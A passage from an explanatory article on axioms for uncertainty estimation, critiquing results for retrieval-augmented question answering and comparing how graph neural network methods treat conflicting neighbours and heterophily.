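
| Method and questions | Axiom 2 satisfied, before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers, PopQA | 7% | 25% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 36% | 50% | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | 34% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
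| Predictive entropy, Natural Questions | 48% | 37% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Predictive entropy uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, and semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning.

The correction raised the AUROC for all four methods tested on all three sets of questions, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Soudani and colleagues take this as evidence for the axioms, but the AUROC also rose where fewer answers satisfied Axiom 2. They chose the constants partly to maximise the AUROC, and MiniCheck adds information that the original methods did not use. They report that reducing the weight on s_new lowered the AUROC, while reducing the other two weights made fewer answers satisfy the axioms. Most of the gain may therefore come from checking the new answer against the document.

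Violations of Axiom 2 remain common partly because the factor is small. In the earlier table, the average for answers that stayed wrong fell from 2.09 to 1.27. Multiplying 1.27 by 1.15 gives 1.46, still well below 2.09.

The axioms can also be wrong for a particular collection of documents. Suppose a model's answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right. A document supports a right answer with probability r and otherwise contradicts it, and it contradicts a wrong answer with the same probability r. If r is 0.9, a contradiction lowers the chance that the answer is right to 31 per cent. If r is 0.5, the chance stays at 80 per cent, and if r is 0.4, it rises to 86 per cent. Axiom 2 therefore holds as long as documents are right more than half the time, which is a weaker condition than the stated assumption. But it requires the wrong change in uncertainty if most documents are wrong, for example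 because somebody has filled the collection with false pages.

### Axioms for graphs

Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, had earlier written axioms for data in which the inputs are connected. In a citation network, for example, each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, and the task is to predict a paper's subject from its words and its neighbours. Their three axioms are:

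- Without neighbours, a node's prediction should depend only on its own features, and uncertainty should be higher if those features differ more from the training data.
- A node with lower epistemic uncertainty should reduce the epistemic uncertainty of its neighbours.
- A node's aleatoric uncertainty should be higher if its neighbours have high aleatoric uncertainty or their predictions conflict.

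The axioms assume homophily, meaning that connected nodes tend to be alike. Stadler and colleagues built a model that provably satisfies them and reported that it outperformed existing methods at uncertainty estimation, including detecting classes left out of training and unusual features.

Damke and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, accept that homophily is often reasonable but dispute the third axiom, which also assumes that more data would not resolve a conflict between neighbours. *CUQ-GNN* (2024) identifies the same assumption. In a molecule or a grid of pixels, a node's neighbourhood does not grow, so the conflict remains and is aleatoric. In a citation network, however, papers keep gaining neighbours as they are cited. In a standard model of growing networks, a node's expected number of neighbours grows with the square root of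 the network's size, so when the network becomes 100 times larger, each existing node has about ten times as many neighbours on average. If most of the new neighbours resemble the node, they will eventually outweigh the conflicting one, which means the uncertainty was epistemic.

The two views lead to different ways of combining predictions. The model from 2021 represents each prediction by counts of evidence for the classes and averages the counts over the neighbourhood. Damke and Hüllermeier keep the predictions separate and form a weighted mixture. Suppose two connected nodes have counts of (19, 1) and (1, 19), and each counts equally:

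| Combination | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the counts: (10, 10) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Mix the two distributions | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Averaging the counts turns two confident, conflicting predictions into strong evidence that both outcomes are equally likely, whereas the mixture preserves the disagreement, which more neighbours could settle. Damke and Hüllermeier report that their model outperformed the earlier one in accuracy and uncertainty estimation, so the earlier model's good results were weak evidence for the third axiom.

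Whether a model satisfies the third axiom also depends on the formula for aleatoric uncertainty. According to Damke and Hüllermeier, the proof for the 2021 model uses 1 minus the highest average class probability, which is more naturally a measure of total uncertainty. Both combinations in the table have an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.5 under that formula, up from 0.05 for each node alone, and both satisfy the axiom.

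Homophily can fail too. In a payment network, fraudsters may deal mostly with honest customers, so being confident about one account gives little reason to be confident that its neighbours are similar. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, report that most uncertainty methods for graphs perform worse when neighbours differ. Their alternative estimates how common a node's internal representations are, taking all the neural network's layers together. It gave the best results on such graphs and matched earlier methods on homophilic ones without explicitly exploiting homophily, so a method can do well without building in the assumption even where it holds. Developers who still want to use the axioms can check them against their own data by counting how many edges join nodes of the same class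 and comparing neighbourhood sizes at two dates.
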